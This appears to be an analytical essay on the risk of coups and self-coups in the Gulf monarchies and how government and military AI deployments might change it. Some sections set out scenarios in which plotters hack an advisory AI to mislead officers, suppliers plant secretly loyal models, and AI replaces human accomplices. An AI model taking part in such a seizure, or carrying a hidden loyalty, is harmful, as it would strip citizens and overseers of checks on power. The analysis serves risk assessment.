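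The emirate of Sharjah has had two failed coups since the UAE was founded. In January 1972, a former ruler whom Britain had removed in 1965 returned with a small armed group and seized the palace. The ruler at the time died in the attack, but federal troops surrounded the building and the attackers soon surrendered.

The 1987 attempt came from inside the government. Sheikh Abdulaziz, who commanded Sharjah's guard, announced that his younger brother Sultan, who was in England, had abdicated over the emirate's debts. Abdulaziz's soldiers held the seat of government, but Sultan flew to Dubai, whose rulers supported him, and denied abdicating. Abu Dhabi seemed to favor Abdulaziz. Within a week, the Federal Supreme Council restored Sultan as ruler and made Abdulaziz his crown prince as a compromise. Sultan dismissed him in 1990.

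The successful plotters were all close relatives of the ruler, and most already held high office. None had to defeat an army, so an AI system that replaced soldiers would have made little difference to most of their coups. Qaboos and Hamad needed very few soldiers, but they needed the rest of the army to accept the result. Officers from outside the ruling families have fared much worse. In 1969, the Saudi authorities arrested hundreds of people, many from the air force, over an alleged plot against the monarchy before any troops had moved.

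### Why a few soldiers can be enough

The theory of coups that Davidson relies on explains why acceptance matters so much. Singh (2014), in *Seizing power*, studied coups in Ghana by top commanders, middle-ranking officers and ordinary soldiers, and compiled a database of all known coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains that Singh was arguing against two older views. One was that a coup is a battle that the stronger or more skillful side wins. The other was that it resembles an election in which officers support the side they agree with.

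Most of the officers Singh interviewed said that their political opinions had mattered little and that they had tried to work out which side would win, to protect themselves and their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses that soldiers often can't tell whether a coup is succeeding and may suffer badly for choosing the losing side. Each officer therefore watches for signs of what the others will do. Both sides also want to govern the country afterward and have reason to avoid a civil war, so the losers usually give up or flee before there is much fighting.

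The plotters' first broadcast can therefore decide whether the coup succeeds, and Singh advises them not to waste it explaining why they acted. He found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often, because generals have more influence over what other officers hear and believe. Erica De Bruin writes, in a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, that plotters who can coordinate enough in advance may not need to move troops visibly and can "simply announce that they have taken power."

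In Singh's account, a senior general can help a coup succeed by convincing other officers that it will. In the Gulf, a crown prince can do the same. When Hamad appeared on television with leading Qataris in 1995, an officer who might have resisted had good reason to think he would be alone. Abdulaziz made a similar announcement in Sharjah, but other rulers publicly backed his brother, and the soldiers Abdulaziz commanded couldn't change those rulers' minds.

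Orbach thinks Singh's theory is broadly right but that Singh pays too little attention to ideology and civilians. In July 1944, German officers who had begun to support the plot against Hitler deserted it when they heard he was alive. In February 1936, rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and undecided commanders seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put them down, after which no one important could support them. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a major television station, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

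The Japanese case may be the most relevant to the Gulf, where soldiers swear loyalty to a ruler. It suggests that plotters need to silence him or persuade the army that he has agreed to go. Qatar's deposed emirs were abroad when they lost their thrones and could not easily reach their officers. Today, an emir abroad could appear on phones across the country within minutes, unless the plotters controlled the networks or the public no longer trusted what it saw on its phones.

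### Why the dynasties have survived

The political scientist Michael Herb argues in *All in the Family* that ruling families are central to Gulf politics, and that the monarchies that survived were those whose families monopolized the most important offices, such as the ministries of defense and the interior. Kings in Egypt, Iraq and Libya governed without many relatives in the cabinet and the army, and officers overthrew all three monarchies between 1952 and 1969.

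Sharing offices among relatives helps a ruling family settle successions and guard against coups. A prince who wants the throne needs his relatives' support and can offer them posts in return. Once they think they know who will win, they have a reason to back him early, while he still has good posts to give. The losers get money or lesser offices, which they could lose by fighting on. AGSI's *All the Kings' Sons* describes how rulers who once treated relatives as potentially deadly rivals came to see them as allies as the expanding state gave rulers more jobs to hand out. With relatives throughout the government and the army, the family can also replace a bad ruler without outside help, and an officer planning a coup is likely to have a prince among his superiors.

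This explains the survival of dynasties better than the survival of rulers. Khalifa and Hamad both took power in Qatar using offices their family had given them. A prince who runs the army limits the emir's power, but he may also be the emir's most dangerous rival.

Ruling families also need outsiders, because they are too small to guard a country alone. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) estimates that the Al Saud made up about 0.2 percent of the Saudi population in the 1990s, and that men aged 20 to 39 made up 14.4 percent. If the family had the same age structure and every prince of that age had joined the security forces, they would have supplied about one member for every 3,500 people. The United States has roughly one police officer for every 500 people, and a government trying to restore order during an internal conflict may need one soldier or policeman for every 50. AI might reduce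 ruling families' dependence on outsiders.

Coup-proofing is the practice of organizing those people so that no small group can take over the state. Between 1949 and 1980, plotters in Arab countries attempted 55 coups, and about half succeeded. Quinlivan found that the Saudi, Iraqi and Syrian governments had since protected themselves in similar ways. They gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and trusted groups, built a second army alongside the regular one, and had several security agencies watch the soldiers and one another. They also encouraged the regular army to concentrate on professional skills, and spent heavily on all these measures.

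In Saudi Arabia, the second army is the National Guard, which grew out of the tribal forces that helped the kingdom's founder conquer the country. It recruits from tribes in and around the central region of Nejd, while the regular army has drawn heavily on the Hejaz in the west. In the 1970s, the government moved the regular army to new bases near the borders and stationed large Guard units around the capital and the oilfields. A rebellious army brigade would have had to get past the Guard to reach Riyadh. By the late 1990s, the Guard had eight brigades and the regular army nine. The Guard only had to be able to stop disloyal troops near the capital and the oilfields, not win a civil war. The air force also limited the fuel in its planes on training flights, so a pilot who turned against the king couldn't fly far.

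Singh's theory suggests another reason a second army helps. Officers who might join a coup have to guess what a separate force with different loyalties will do, and the plotters can't easily speak for both forces. Powell (2017) cites several studies in which coup-proofing reduced the likelihood of coups, and others in which it seriously weakened armies against their enemies. But De Bruin found that creating a rival force can provoke a coup attempt, because officers may act before it becomes strong enough to stop them.

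Oil money pays for the soldiers and the princes, and it also buys wider support. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through other Arab countries, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on wages, housing and other benefits. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government funded mainly by income such as oil revenue, and some think this funding largely explains why the Gulf monarchies have lasted, though Herb disagrees. Libya and Iran are hard for the theory to explain, because both had large oil incomes when their monarchies fell in 1969 and 1979. Money probably makes it easier for a ruling family to reach a bargain, but it doesn't ensure the family will keep it.

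### From family bargaining to one ruler

For about half a century, different princes controlled Saudi Arabia's main armed forces. Prince Sultan ran the defense ministry from the early 1960s until his death in 2011, and Prince Nayef ran the interior ministry from 1975 until he died in 2012. Prince Abdullah kept command of the National Guard even after he became king in 2005, then passed it to his son Miteb in 2010. Each had his own soldiers or police, so none could easily overpower the others.

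King Salman ended that arrangement soon after he came to the throne in January 2015. He immediately made his son Mohammed bin Salman defense minister. On June 21, 2017, he made his son crown prince, replacing Mohammed bin Nayef, the son's older cousin, who was also interior minister. According to the official account, 31 of the 34 members of the Allegiance Council, a body of senior princes, approved the change, and state television showed Mohammed bin Nayef pledging allegiance to his cousin. The New York Times and other outlets, citing people close to the family, reported that guards had held Mohammed bin Nayef overnight, taken his phones and pressed him to resign. A Saudi official denied this. If the reports are correct, a few palace guards were enough to remove one of the most powerful security officials in the Middle East.

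In July, the king transferred the interior ministry's main intelligence and special forces to a new agency under his own authority. On November 4, he dismissed Prince Miteb as head of the National Guard. The same night, security forces began detaining Miteb and many other princes, ministers and businessmen, holding most of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. A new anti-corruption committee chaired by the crown prince had ordered the detentions. The government later said it had recovered more than $100 billion in settlements, while critics called the detentions a purge.

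These events were a lawful succession decision, even if guards coerced the man who lost, because the king had the legal authority to choose his heir and dismiss his ministers. Some commentators have called them a palace coup, but no one replaced the king. The case for calling them a self-coup is stronger, since they ended the division of forces that had restrained earlier kings, but that division was a custom and the king broke no law by ending it. He did not need AI and met almost no resistance, which shows how quickly a Gulf ruler can remove checks that have no legal basis.

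Power in Abu Dhabi has also become more concentrated, though less completely. According to AGSI, Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince and the emirate's effective ruler, promoted his son Khaled, who joined its main governing council in 2019, a new economic council in 2020 and the board of the state oil company in 2021. Mohamed became president in 2022 and named Khaled crown prince of Abu Dhabi in March 2023. He passed over his brothers but gave them senior posts the same day. Sheikh Tahnoun became a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, and another brother became a vice president of the UAE. The family still shares senior posts, but the succession has moved to Mohamed's branch.

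Rulers in Bahrain, Oman and Qatar have also favored their sons. AGSI suggests that this could strain some families at first but make successions more predictable later. BTI's *Overview United Arab Emirates*, from a German index of political and economic change, finds that appointing a new crown prince has already reinforced the country's succession arrangements.

Research on European monarchies supports the idea that a clear heir makes a throne safer. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found that between 1000 and 1800, rulers were much less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited. Courtiers knew whom to support next, and a young heir had time to wait. But a Gulf heir may already control the army and grow tired of waiting, as Hamad did before he deposed his father in 1995.

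Personal rule has a less straightforward effect on the risk of a coup. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of them. In his account, a ruler's allies can restrain him only while they can credibly threaten to overthrow him. Every office he takes from them weakens that threat and makes it easier to take the next one. Coups should therefore be most likely while he is gathering power, and become rare once he has it. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz have found that highly personal dictatorships are more likely than others to end violently.

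If Svolik's account fits Saudi Arabia, the crown prince has probably passed the period of greatest danger. But personal rule may also have increased the power that a successful coup would capture. In 2010, a plotter would have had to deal with three branches of the family, each with its own armed men. Now the same forces answer to one small circle, and someone who controlled that circle, or could issue orders in its name, might gain control of all of them at once, though their commanders could still refuse to obey. No one seems to have tested this second point with data.

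### How shallow Gulf institutions are

Gulf institutions have little legal power over rulers. Citizens of the UAE and Saudi Arabia can't vote their rulers out, and no court or assembly in either country can overrule them. Kuwait's parliament has had more power than any other in the Gulf, and in January 2006 it voted to remove a new emir who was too ill to rule. But in May 2024, another emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, although the constitution allows its suspension only under martial law. He announced this in a televised speech, and no institution stopped him. This was probably the clearest recent example of a self-coup in the Gulf.

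The same institutions are better at surviving a change of ruler. After a nephew shot and killed King Faisal in 1975, Faisal's half-brother Khalid became king that day, and the government carried on. When Oman's childless Sultan Qaboos died in January 2020, the country had a new sultan within a day. The rulers on the UAE's Federal Supreme Council reversed a coup in Sharjah after the plotter had taken over the government. This institutional depth protects the dynasty and the state but does little to protect citizens from them. Much of it comes from families and customs that the indices do not measure.

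The third premise is therefore strongest when the person seeking more power is already the ruler. Few people now have the means to refuse a Saudi king, while a president of the UAE still has to deal with the rulers of the six other emirates, although Abu Dhabi has most of the money and soldiers. The premise is much weaker for a colonel or an official, who in either country would have to get past princes, rival units and informers. A close relative of the ruler who already ran part of the security services would face fewer of these obstacles, and men in that position carried out both of Qatar's successful coups.

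## Who could seize power, and whom AI would replace

A coup takes power illegally, a definition that is hard to apply where the ruler makes the law. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, whose list of coups since 1950 many political scientists use, count only illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. Under that definition, a king who takes more power for himself isn't staging a coup. Davidson and colleagues also count self-coups, but they accept that democratic backsliding can only happen in a democracy. When an autocrat uses the same techniques, such as replacing officials with loyal AI and undermining his opponents, they call it consolidating power.

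A self-coup is more possible in the UAE than in Saudi Arabia because the UAE's president has more law to break. The UAE's constitution leaves the seven emirates every power it doesn't give to the federation. A president who took over another emirate's government by force, or stopped the Federal Supreme Council from meeting, would violate it. A Saudi king has almost no law to break, because he can amend the Basic Law by decree. He is limited mainly by people who might refuse to help him. If he used AI to do without them, he would be entrenching himself, or making his existing hold on power harder to end. Entrenchment may be as bad for his subjects as a coup, but a data center could make one feasible without the other.

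Five kinds of seizure seem possible. Each depends on a position someone might hold, and whoever held it would have the same opportunity.

| Who seizes power | Is it a coup in the strict sense? | Which risk factor helps most |
|---|---|---|
| A relative who replaces the ruler | Yes, unless the family agreed beforehand | Exclusive access |
| A ruler who removes the last limits on his power | In the UAE, yes, if he breaks the constitution; in Saudi Arabia, usually entrenchment | Singular loyalty |
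| An official who oversees both security and AI | Yes, even if the ruler keeps his title | Exclusive access |
| A company executive or foreign government that controls the models | Yes, if someone inside the state takes power; otherwise foreign intervention | Secret loyalty |
| Someone who uses Gulf machines to seize power abroad | Yes, in the other country | Exclusive access |

### How each seizure might work

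A relative who wants the throne still has to convince the army that he has won. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most officers take advice from the same AI system. A few senior plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup already has broad military support. In Singh's theory, this message would serve the same purpose as the first radio broadcast, and it would come from a source each officer consults every day. The relative would need better hacking tools than anyone else has, or help from one of the system's administrators.

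Singular loyalty would usually work against him, because systems that obey the ruler would defend the ruler. But someone has to tell those systems who the ruler is. In Sharjah in 1987, the deposed ruler could deny in public that he had abdicated, and other rulers could decide to believe him. By contrast, an AI system that checks credentials might obey whoever had changed the record. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less context than people by default and to be easier to fool.

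Singular loyalty is most useful to a ruler who wants to remove the last limits on his power. In the UAE, those limits come partly from the other emirates. Dubai kept its own armed force until the 1990s and still has its own police. If the federal army relied on machines that obeyed the president, he would need the other rulers' consent less. Davidson and colleagues point out that even a head of state who can't make military AI attack might be able to stop it from intervening against him. Secret loyalty would add little for the president, since he already has the authority to demand open loyalty.

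South Korea had a seizure of power of the third kind in 1979, without any AI. The head of the intelligence agency shot the president dead in October. The general who ran the army's security command took charge of the investigation, and in December he used it to arrest the army's chief of staff. His command had tapped the army's telephones, so he knew what loyal commanders were planning and could act before they did. He became president within a year.

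An official who oversaw both the security services and their AI would have a similar advantage. He could be the first to learn which officers were unhappy, and he could influence what the ruler saw. He might leave the ruler on the throne and govern through him, which would still be a coup because control of the state would have changed hands illegally. With enough technical help, he could also make the ruler's own systems secretly loyal to himself. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser also controls G42, and anyone who succeeded him in both posts would have the same opportunity. But the ruler can dismiss such an official. In 2017, the Saudi king removed an interior minister and a National Guard commander with very little trouble.

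An outsider who controls the models has no soldiers in the country and no claim to rule it, so he would probably need a partner inside. *Private algorithms and public force* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) argues that Gulf governments may come to depend on private companies for parts of their intelligence analysis and military planning. The companies often control the design, training data and computing resources needed to keep these systems up to date. An executive could in principle give a ministry a model that secretly favored one prince. Davidson and colleagues think secretly loyal systems might also give the prince's rivals bad advice. A foreign government could demand that a company based in its territory do the same. The company would risk losing all its other government customers if anyone found out, so this is probably the least likely of the five for now. It would also be the hardest for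 the ruler to detect.

The fifth kind would take place outside the Gulf. Tech Policy Press recounts how Gulf countries used their wealth after the Arab Spring to prop up Arab governments and back counterrevolutionary forces in the region. After Egypt's army removed the elected president in July 2013, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait promised Egypt $12 billion within about a week. That money arrived after the coup, whereas AI could help plotters earlier, with planning, hacking and propaganda, while running on machines that the target government couldn't reach. Gulf officials would also have less reason to refuse, because their own ruler would be in no danger. No public evidence shows that any Gulf state has used AI in this way.

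### Whose help a ruler needs today

Citizens are a small minority in the UAE. The government last published a count of citizens in 2010, when they numbered about 948,000 of the country's 8.3 million residents, or 11.5 percent. The population has since passed 11 million, and citizens probably make up about a tenth of it. Citizens are a majority in Saudi Arabia, where the 2022 census counted 18.8 million Saudis among 32.2 million residents, or 58 percent.

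A country with so few citizens has trouble finding enough soldiers. The International Institute for Strategic Studies has put the UAE's active forces at about 63,000. If the country has a million citizens and a third of the men are between 20 and 39, filling every post with citizens would take nearly 40 percent of the men in that age group. The UAE has conscripted male citizens since 2014, and it also hires foreigners. A retired Australian general commanded its Presidential Guard for years. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Abu Dhabi had hired a company to form a battalion of 800 foreign troops, many of them Colombian, whose possible tasks included putting down internal revolts. Saudi Arabia recruits mainly Saudis, but it uses British and American contractors to maintain aircraft and train the National Guard.

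Foreign soldiers can refuse orders and have little reason to die for a ruler, but they are poorly placed to organize against him. They have no relatives in the palace or the crowd, and he can send them home. Citizen officers are more dangerous to him because they have families, tribes and former classmates who might join them.

Oil revenue makes a ruler less dependent on the population. A government funded by taxes has to bargain with people who resist, because it needs them to work, earn and pay. Oil revenue depends instead on wells, customers and the people who keep the oil flowing. The UAE has no personal income tax. Saudi Arabia raised its value-added tax to 15 percent in 2020, but oil still supplied about 60 percent of government revenue in 2024. Citizens therefore can't put much pressure on the ruler by withholding taxes, though they can still refuse to work or obey.

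Foreign workers do most of the private-sector work, so in theory they could stop the economy by striking. But most depend on an employer for their right to stay. When thousands of workers at a Dubai construction company went on strike for higher pay in May 2013, the authorities deported some of them. Long before AI, the Gulf states began to replace their citizens' labor with that of foreigners, who have no political rights. Replacing those foreigners with machines would change the economy a great deal but remove few checks on a ruler.

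### Which of them AI could replace

AI would probably replace civil servants and intelligence analysts first, because most of their work happens on a screen. They seldom defy a ruler openly, but they can lose a file, ask for written orders or warn the person they are supposed to investigate. An obedient AI system would do none of these. Davidson and colleagues add that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff. In a state where the law already allows the ruler almost anything, a shortage of trusted officials may be one of the more important limits on him.

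Gulf rulers could replace officials with AI without firing them. Public jobs are part of what the state offers citizens in return for accepting its rule, so mass dismissals would be risky. A ruler with oil money could keep paying the officials while AI did their work. They would lose their ability to obstruct him but would have less cause to protest than if they had lost their salaries.

Soldiers, palace guards and aircraft mechanics will be harder to replace, because AI would need robots that could do physical work reliably. Davidson and colleagues think that replacing soldiers could become dangerous before an army is fully automated. They cite coups in which 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers took power in Ghana in 1981, while other forces did not intervene. A unit of a few hundred robot guards could therefore be enough for a plotter to seize power if no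 one else resisted. It might also be enough to protect a ruler from such a plotter.

Rulers give relatives military commands because they trust them more than outsiders. AI could take over that role, but not a prince's place in the family or his right to be consulted about the succession. A prince who saw machines taking over his brigade would know he was about to become less important, and he might act while he still had soldiers. De Bruin found that new rival forces can provoke coups for much the same reason. A Gulf ruler could therefore be in the most danger when he has started to automate his forces but hasn't finished.

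### AI in Gulf governments

The UAE has announced more of this than it has done. In April 2026, its prime minister promised to move half of the federal government's sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions without a person directing each one. According to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM, he described the goal as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and said that the government would assess ministers partly on how fast they adopted agentic AI. This gives them much more reason to hurry than to ask who could later misuse the systems.

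By September, the first phase had mainly involved surveying the government's work, setting priorities and training staff. The projects would start in the next phase, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). The first services on the list are for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026), which doesn't mention the army or the intelligence services.

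The target may also have become easier to meet. The full strategy the Cabinet approved on November 25 aimed for half of government operations to use "models supported by Agentic AI", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, an executive at an Emirati finance company said 50 percent was achievable if it meant services in which AI assists people, but he thought trust and accountability would hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

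The strategy includes a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. They will reach it through a single "National AI Gateway", and at least 90 percent of the government's agentic systems should run on secure government infrastructure. This arrangement is reasonable protection against foreign spies, but it could also let whoever administers the gateway watch, block or alter much of the government's AI work. The chairman of the Presidential Court, a brother of the president, oversees the project, and the minister of cabinet affairs runs it. If the federal government comes to depend more on the gateway, the other emirates will have more at stake in who controls it.

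The UAE relies on more than one supplier. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 Emirati and international companies have joined FedAI. Nine companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and G42's subsidiary Inception42, will help train 80,000 federal employees, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one company to betray the government, but it helps less against an insider, because agents from all 17 companies might pass through the same gateway.

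A "Cabinet AI Advisor" comes closest to the advice system in the scenario about the hacked army. It has 32 AI assistants that analyze policies and laws, make recommendations to ministers, and monitor decisions and how officials carry them out, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The prime minister unveiled it in September, and it isn't clear how much ministers use it. If they came to rely on it, someone who could change its recommendations could influence the whole Cabinet at once.

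Abu Dhabi has its own program. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements there. One will bring Frontier, its platform for coordinating AI agents, to ADNOC, the state oil company. G42 signed through Inception42, and the system will run OpenAI's models on machines in the UAE, as The National's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026) reports. The agents will first plan oilfield development and estimate the value of each barrel still underground. Human experts will supervise the important decisions. More than 40,000 ADNOC employees already have ChatGPT Enterprise, a simpler product, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*.

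An AI system that plans oilfields can't depose a ruler, but it could make oil workers' strikes less effective. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, pays for much of the state, and its engineers are among the few people who could seriously hurt a ruler by refusing to work. In 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut exports sharply and helped bring down the shah. If AI agents took over most of ADNOC's planning and trading, such a strike would be weaker, although the company would still need workers to repair its pumps.

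Another agreement covers converting Abu Dhabi's rules into a form AI can read, so that AI can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. This is in use only in a pilot for food imports, and officials still make the final decisions.

Oracle has the broadest ambition. Fortune (2025) reported that its chairman urged governments at a Dubai summit in February 2025 to combine the data they hold on their citizens for AI to use. He wants Stargate UAE to link every government agency's data to advanced models, according to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, but Oracle hasn't shown that every agency is connected. If it succeeded, officials could use the combined records to process pension claims faster, but also to list everyone related to a dismissed officer.

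Less is public about Saudi Arabia. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, founded in 2019, answers to the prime minister, who is also the crown prince. It runs a government app that most residents use, and it helps monitor crowds at the hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. Humain also has government customers, but it hasn't said what they use its machines for.

### Police and armed forces

The Gulf states have taken AI furthest in surveillance. Since 2018, Dubai's Oyoon program has linked cameras across the city to facial recognition software, and the police credited it with 319 arrests that year. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and foreign leaders. Neither the camera program nor the phone hacking needed a large data center.

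The newer police projects are mostly exhibits or plans. Gulf News' *Dubai Police unveil AI patrols, smart security at ISNR 2026* (2026) describes a self-driving patrol car for surveillance and rapid response that the force showed at a trade fair in May 2026. The force's list of ten opportunities for AI in policing by 2040 includes swarms of AI agents and autonomous patrols, according to WAM's *Dubai Police outline 10 emerging AI opportunities to shape policing by 2040* (2026). Abu Dhabi Police started a program in May to prepare its staff to use AI, though WAM's *Abu Dhabi Police implements 'AI READY' initiative* (2026) gives few details. It also has a talking robot officer that teaches people about road safety. In Khaleej Times' *AI powers the next generation of policing and public safety* (2026), executives at the consultancy Deloitte said that the technology was helping officers, not replacing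 them. Deloitte has an interest in selling such systems, but the public evidence seems to support the executives' claim.

Weapons are further along. EDGE, Abu Dhabi's state-owned arms group, assembles drones and missiles in the emirate, and the war with Iran has increased demand for them, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026). In January 2026, the UAE's Ministry of Defense ordered 168 unmanned helicopters from EDGE. WAM's *EDGE secures order to supply 168 advanced unmanned helicopters* (2026) describes 76 as suited to gathering intelligence and 92 to carrying supplies, so they would be of limited use for seizing a palace. EDGE also led the integration of autonomous systems for a UAE Navy trial in October, according to Naval Today's *EDGE supports UAE Navy trial of autonomous systems* (2026).

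Swarming software probably deserves the most attention. EDGE has agreed with SIRBAI, an Abu Dhabi company, to explore using SIRBAI's software across EDGE's drones, including armed ones. The software would put command, mission planning and coordination on one platform and help recognize targets, according to a company announcement published by Zawya, *SIRBAI partners with EDGE to advance AI-powered swarming capabilities* (2026). EDGE tested it before signing, but the announcement doesn't show that any Emirati unit uses it. Such software could let a few operators direct drones that once needed many crews. Those operators could still refuse an order, but a plotter would have to win over far fewer people.

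None of these weapons can replace an infantry battalion. Drones can watch a road or destroy a column of trucks, but they can't guard a prisoner or occupy a ministry. Human soldiers still guard rulers in the Gulf, as they do elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues note that military AI today is built to follow instructions, and that its human operators are responsible for using it lawfully.

### Would AI protect the ruler?

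Better surveillance could make coups harder by helping rulers discover plots. Some evidence comes from China, where Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest and that these purchases reduced later protests. Tech Policy Press expects better AI to help Gulf governments suppress dissent, given their record of using technology for surveillance and for repression abroad.

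The objection holds for colonels and probably for most princes. Plots are exposed through meetings, messages and people who change their minds, and AI is good at detecting all of these. But AI could also reduce the number of plotters. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. The plot has about a 36 percent chance of staying secret. If AI surveillance raises each person's chance of exposing it to 20 percent, the chance of secrecy falls to about 1 percent. But if AI also does the work of 17 of the plotters, the chance of secrecy rises to about 51 percent, which is higher than it was for 20 plotters without AI surveillance.

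The numbers are invented, and real plotters' risks aren't independent. Still, the example shows why surveillance alone wouldn't determine whether a coup was feasible. The three plotters would need AI that could do the work of the accomplices they lacked, and they would have to use it without the ruler noticing. An ordinary officer's use of the AI would be logged, but someone who ran the logs wouldn't have this problem, nor would a supplier whose model the government couldn't inspect.

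AI surveillance would therefore make the ruler safer from most people but more dependent on the few who manage it. He could divide the work among rival agencies and have each watch the others, as Gulf rulers have done with soldiers, but a single national gateway concentrates the work instead. He could also run the system himself, but no ruler has time to check thousands of AI agents, so he would have to trust people or other machines to do it.

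The objection also does not apply to a self-coup, because whatever protects a ruler from his relatives also helps him remove the limits they place on him.

### What current deployments make easier

The systems in use in late 2026 help most with the second of the five kinds of seizure, in which a ruler removes the last limits on his power. Cameras, phone hacking and combined records help him find and isolate people who might resist. The effect is still modest, because people run these systems and soldiers would have to act on what the systems found. In Saudi Arabia, the systems would mostly entrench the ruler. In the UAE, they could contribute to a self-coup if a president turned them on the other emirates.

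A takeover by an official in charge of both security and AI comes next. Surveillance already gives such an official information that the ruler lacks, as it did in South Korea. FedAI could give him much more once ministries use it for their daily work, but the Cabinet approved it only in November 2026.

A relative without such a post has gained almost nothing so far and has to evade better surveillance. Outside suppliers have some influence because the ministries and the oil company are now their customers. But there is no sign that they control any system that could decide a struggle for power. A coup abroad could draw on Gulf drones, money and hacking, all of which the Gulf states had before the large data centers.

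Almost none of this depends on where the servers are. Oyoon began years before Stargate UAE, ADNOC's staff could use ChatGPT from servers in another country, and the drones carry their own computers. The main exception is the government's wish to keep 90 percent of its AI agents on secure infrastructure, because a ruler or official could keep using those agents after a foreign supplier objected.

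## Outside protectors and the 2026 war

A Gulf ruler who had removed every limit on his power at home would still depend on the United States for weapons and for protection against Iran. When Britain was the region's protector, British officials helped replace the rulers of Abu Dhabi in 1966 and Oman in 1970. If the United States were willing to act against an AI-enabled coup, it could provide a check that Gulf institutions lack.

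### American forces and promises

The table lists the main American bases and weapons in three Gulf states and what Washington has publicly promised each of them. The promises all date from before the war.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main US base | Al Dhafra Air Base | Prince Sultan Air Base | Al Udeid Air Base |
| Major US weapons | F-16 fighters, Patriot and THAAD missile defenses | F-15 fighters, Patriot and THAAD; F-35 fighters promised in 2025 | F-15 fighters, Patriot |
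| Formal status | Major defense partner | Major non-NATO ally | Major non-NATO ally |
| Main commitment | Defense cooperation agreement, in force since 2019; text not public | Strategic Defense Agreement of November 2025; only a summary is public | Executive order of October 2025 |

None of these commitments clearly covers a coup. The most explicit, the Qatar order, promises to protect the country against "external attack", so it would not apply if a prince deposed the emir from inside the palace. Any later president can also revoke the order.

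An earlier president, Ronald Reagan, did talk about threats from within. In October 1981, two years after the Iranian revolution, he said the United States would not let Saudi Arabia become "an Iran". But his reason was that the West couldn't let the kingdom be taken over by anyone who would shut off its oil. A usurper who kept exporting oil would have given him much less reason to intervene.

The war has made the bases harder to use. AGSI's *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary* describes damage at Prince Sultan and severe damage at the US naval base in Bahrain, and cites a Pentagon estimate of at least $5 billion for repairs across the region. Iran forced Washington to move soldiers and aircraft to Israel, Jordan and farther away, according to The Straits Times' *Are America’s vast Gulf bases worth rebuilding?* (2026). A late-November Russian report relaying the Washington Post,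 72news.ru's *Пентагон вывел большую часть военных с базы в Бахрейне из-за атак Ирана* (2026), said only a small part of the American force remained in Bahrain.

Washington hasn't decided to leave the Gulf altogether. Arab News' *Could the US pull its forces from the Gulf?* sets out three options: rebuild and fortify the main bases, spread forces over a wider network, or keep few permanent troops and send ships and aircraft when needed. David Petraeus, who once commanded US forces in the region, called the Gulf bases "no longer viable". US planes in Jordan could still reach Abu Dhabi, but American officers who no longer worked beside Emirati officers would probably have less warning of a plot and less influence over how the Emirati army responded.

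The Gulf states have other protectors, but these are unlikely to restrain a ruler. In March 2011, Saudi Arabia and the UAE sent about 1,500 soldiers and police to Bahrain to support its king during mass protests. They might also help a neighboring ruler facing a coup, but they would have little reason to oppose a ruler who was removing the limits on his own power.

### What Washington could do about a coup

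American recognition would matter most in the first few hours. By saying that it still recognized the deposed ruler, the United States could persuade undecided officers that he would win, much as Dubai's support helped the ruler of Sharjah in 1987. This support would be especially valuable if the plotters controlled the country's networks and could fake an abdication, because American officers could contact Emirati commanders through American channels.

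Recognition also affects who controls the state's money. Abu Dhabi's state funds hold well over a trillion dollars, much of it invested in the United States, where courts generally give control of a foreign state's property to the government the president recognizes. But controlling money held abroad may not be enough to rule. In 2019, the United States recognized the head of Venezuela's legislature as president and gave him access to Venezuelan accounts in American banks, but Nicolás Maduro, who had the army's support, stayed in power.

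Sanctions usually work by giving a ruler's supporters a reason to desert him. They would work less well against someone who had replaced many of those supporters with AI. Washington could also cut off chips and models, though this would hurt a new ruler more over the following years than in his first week.

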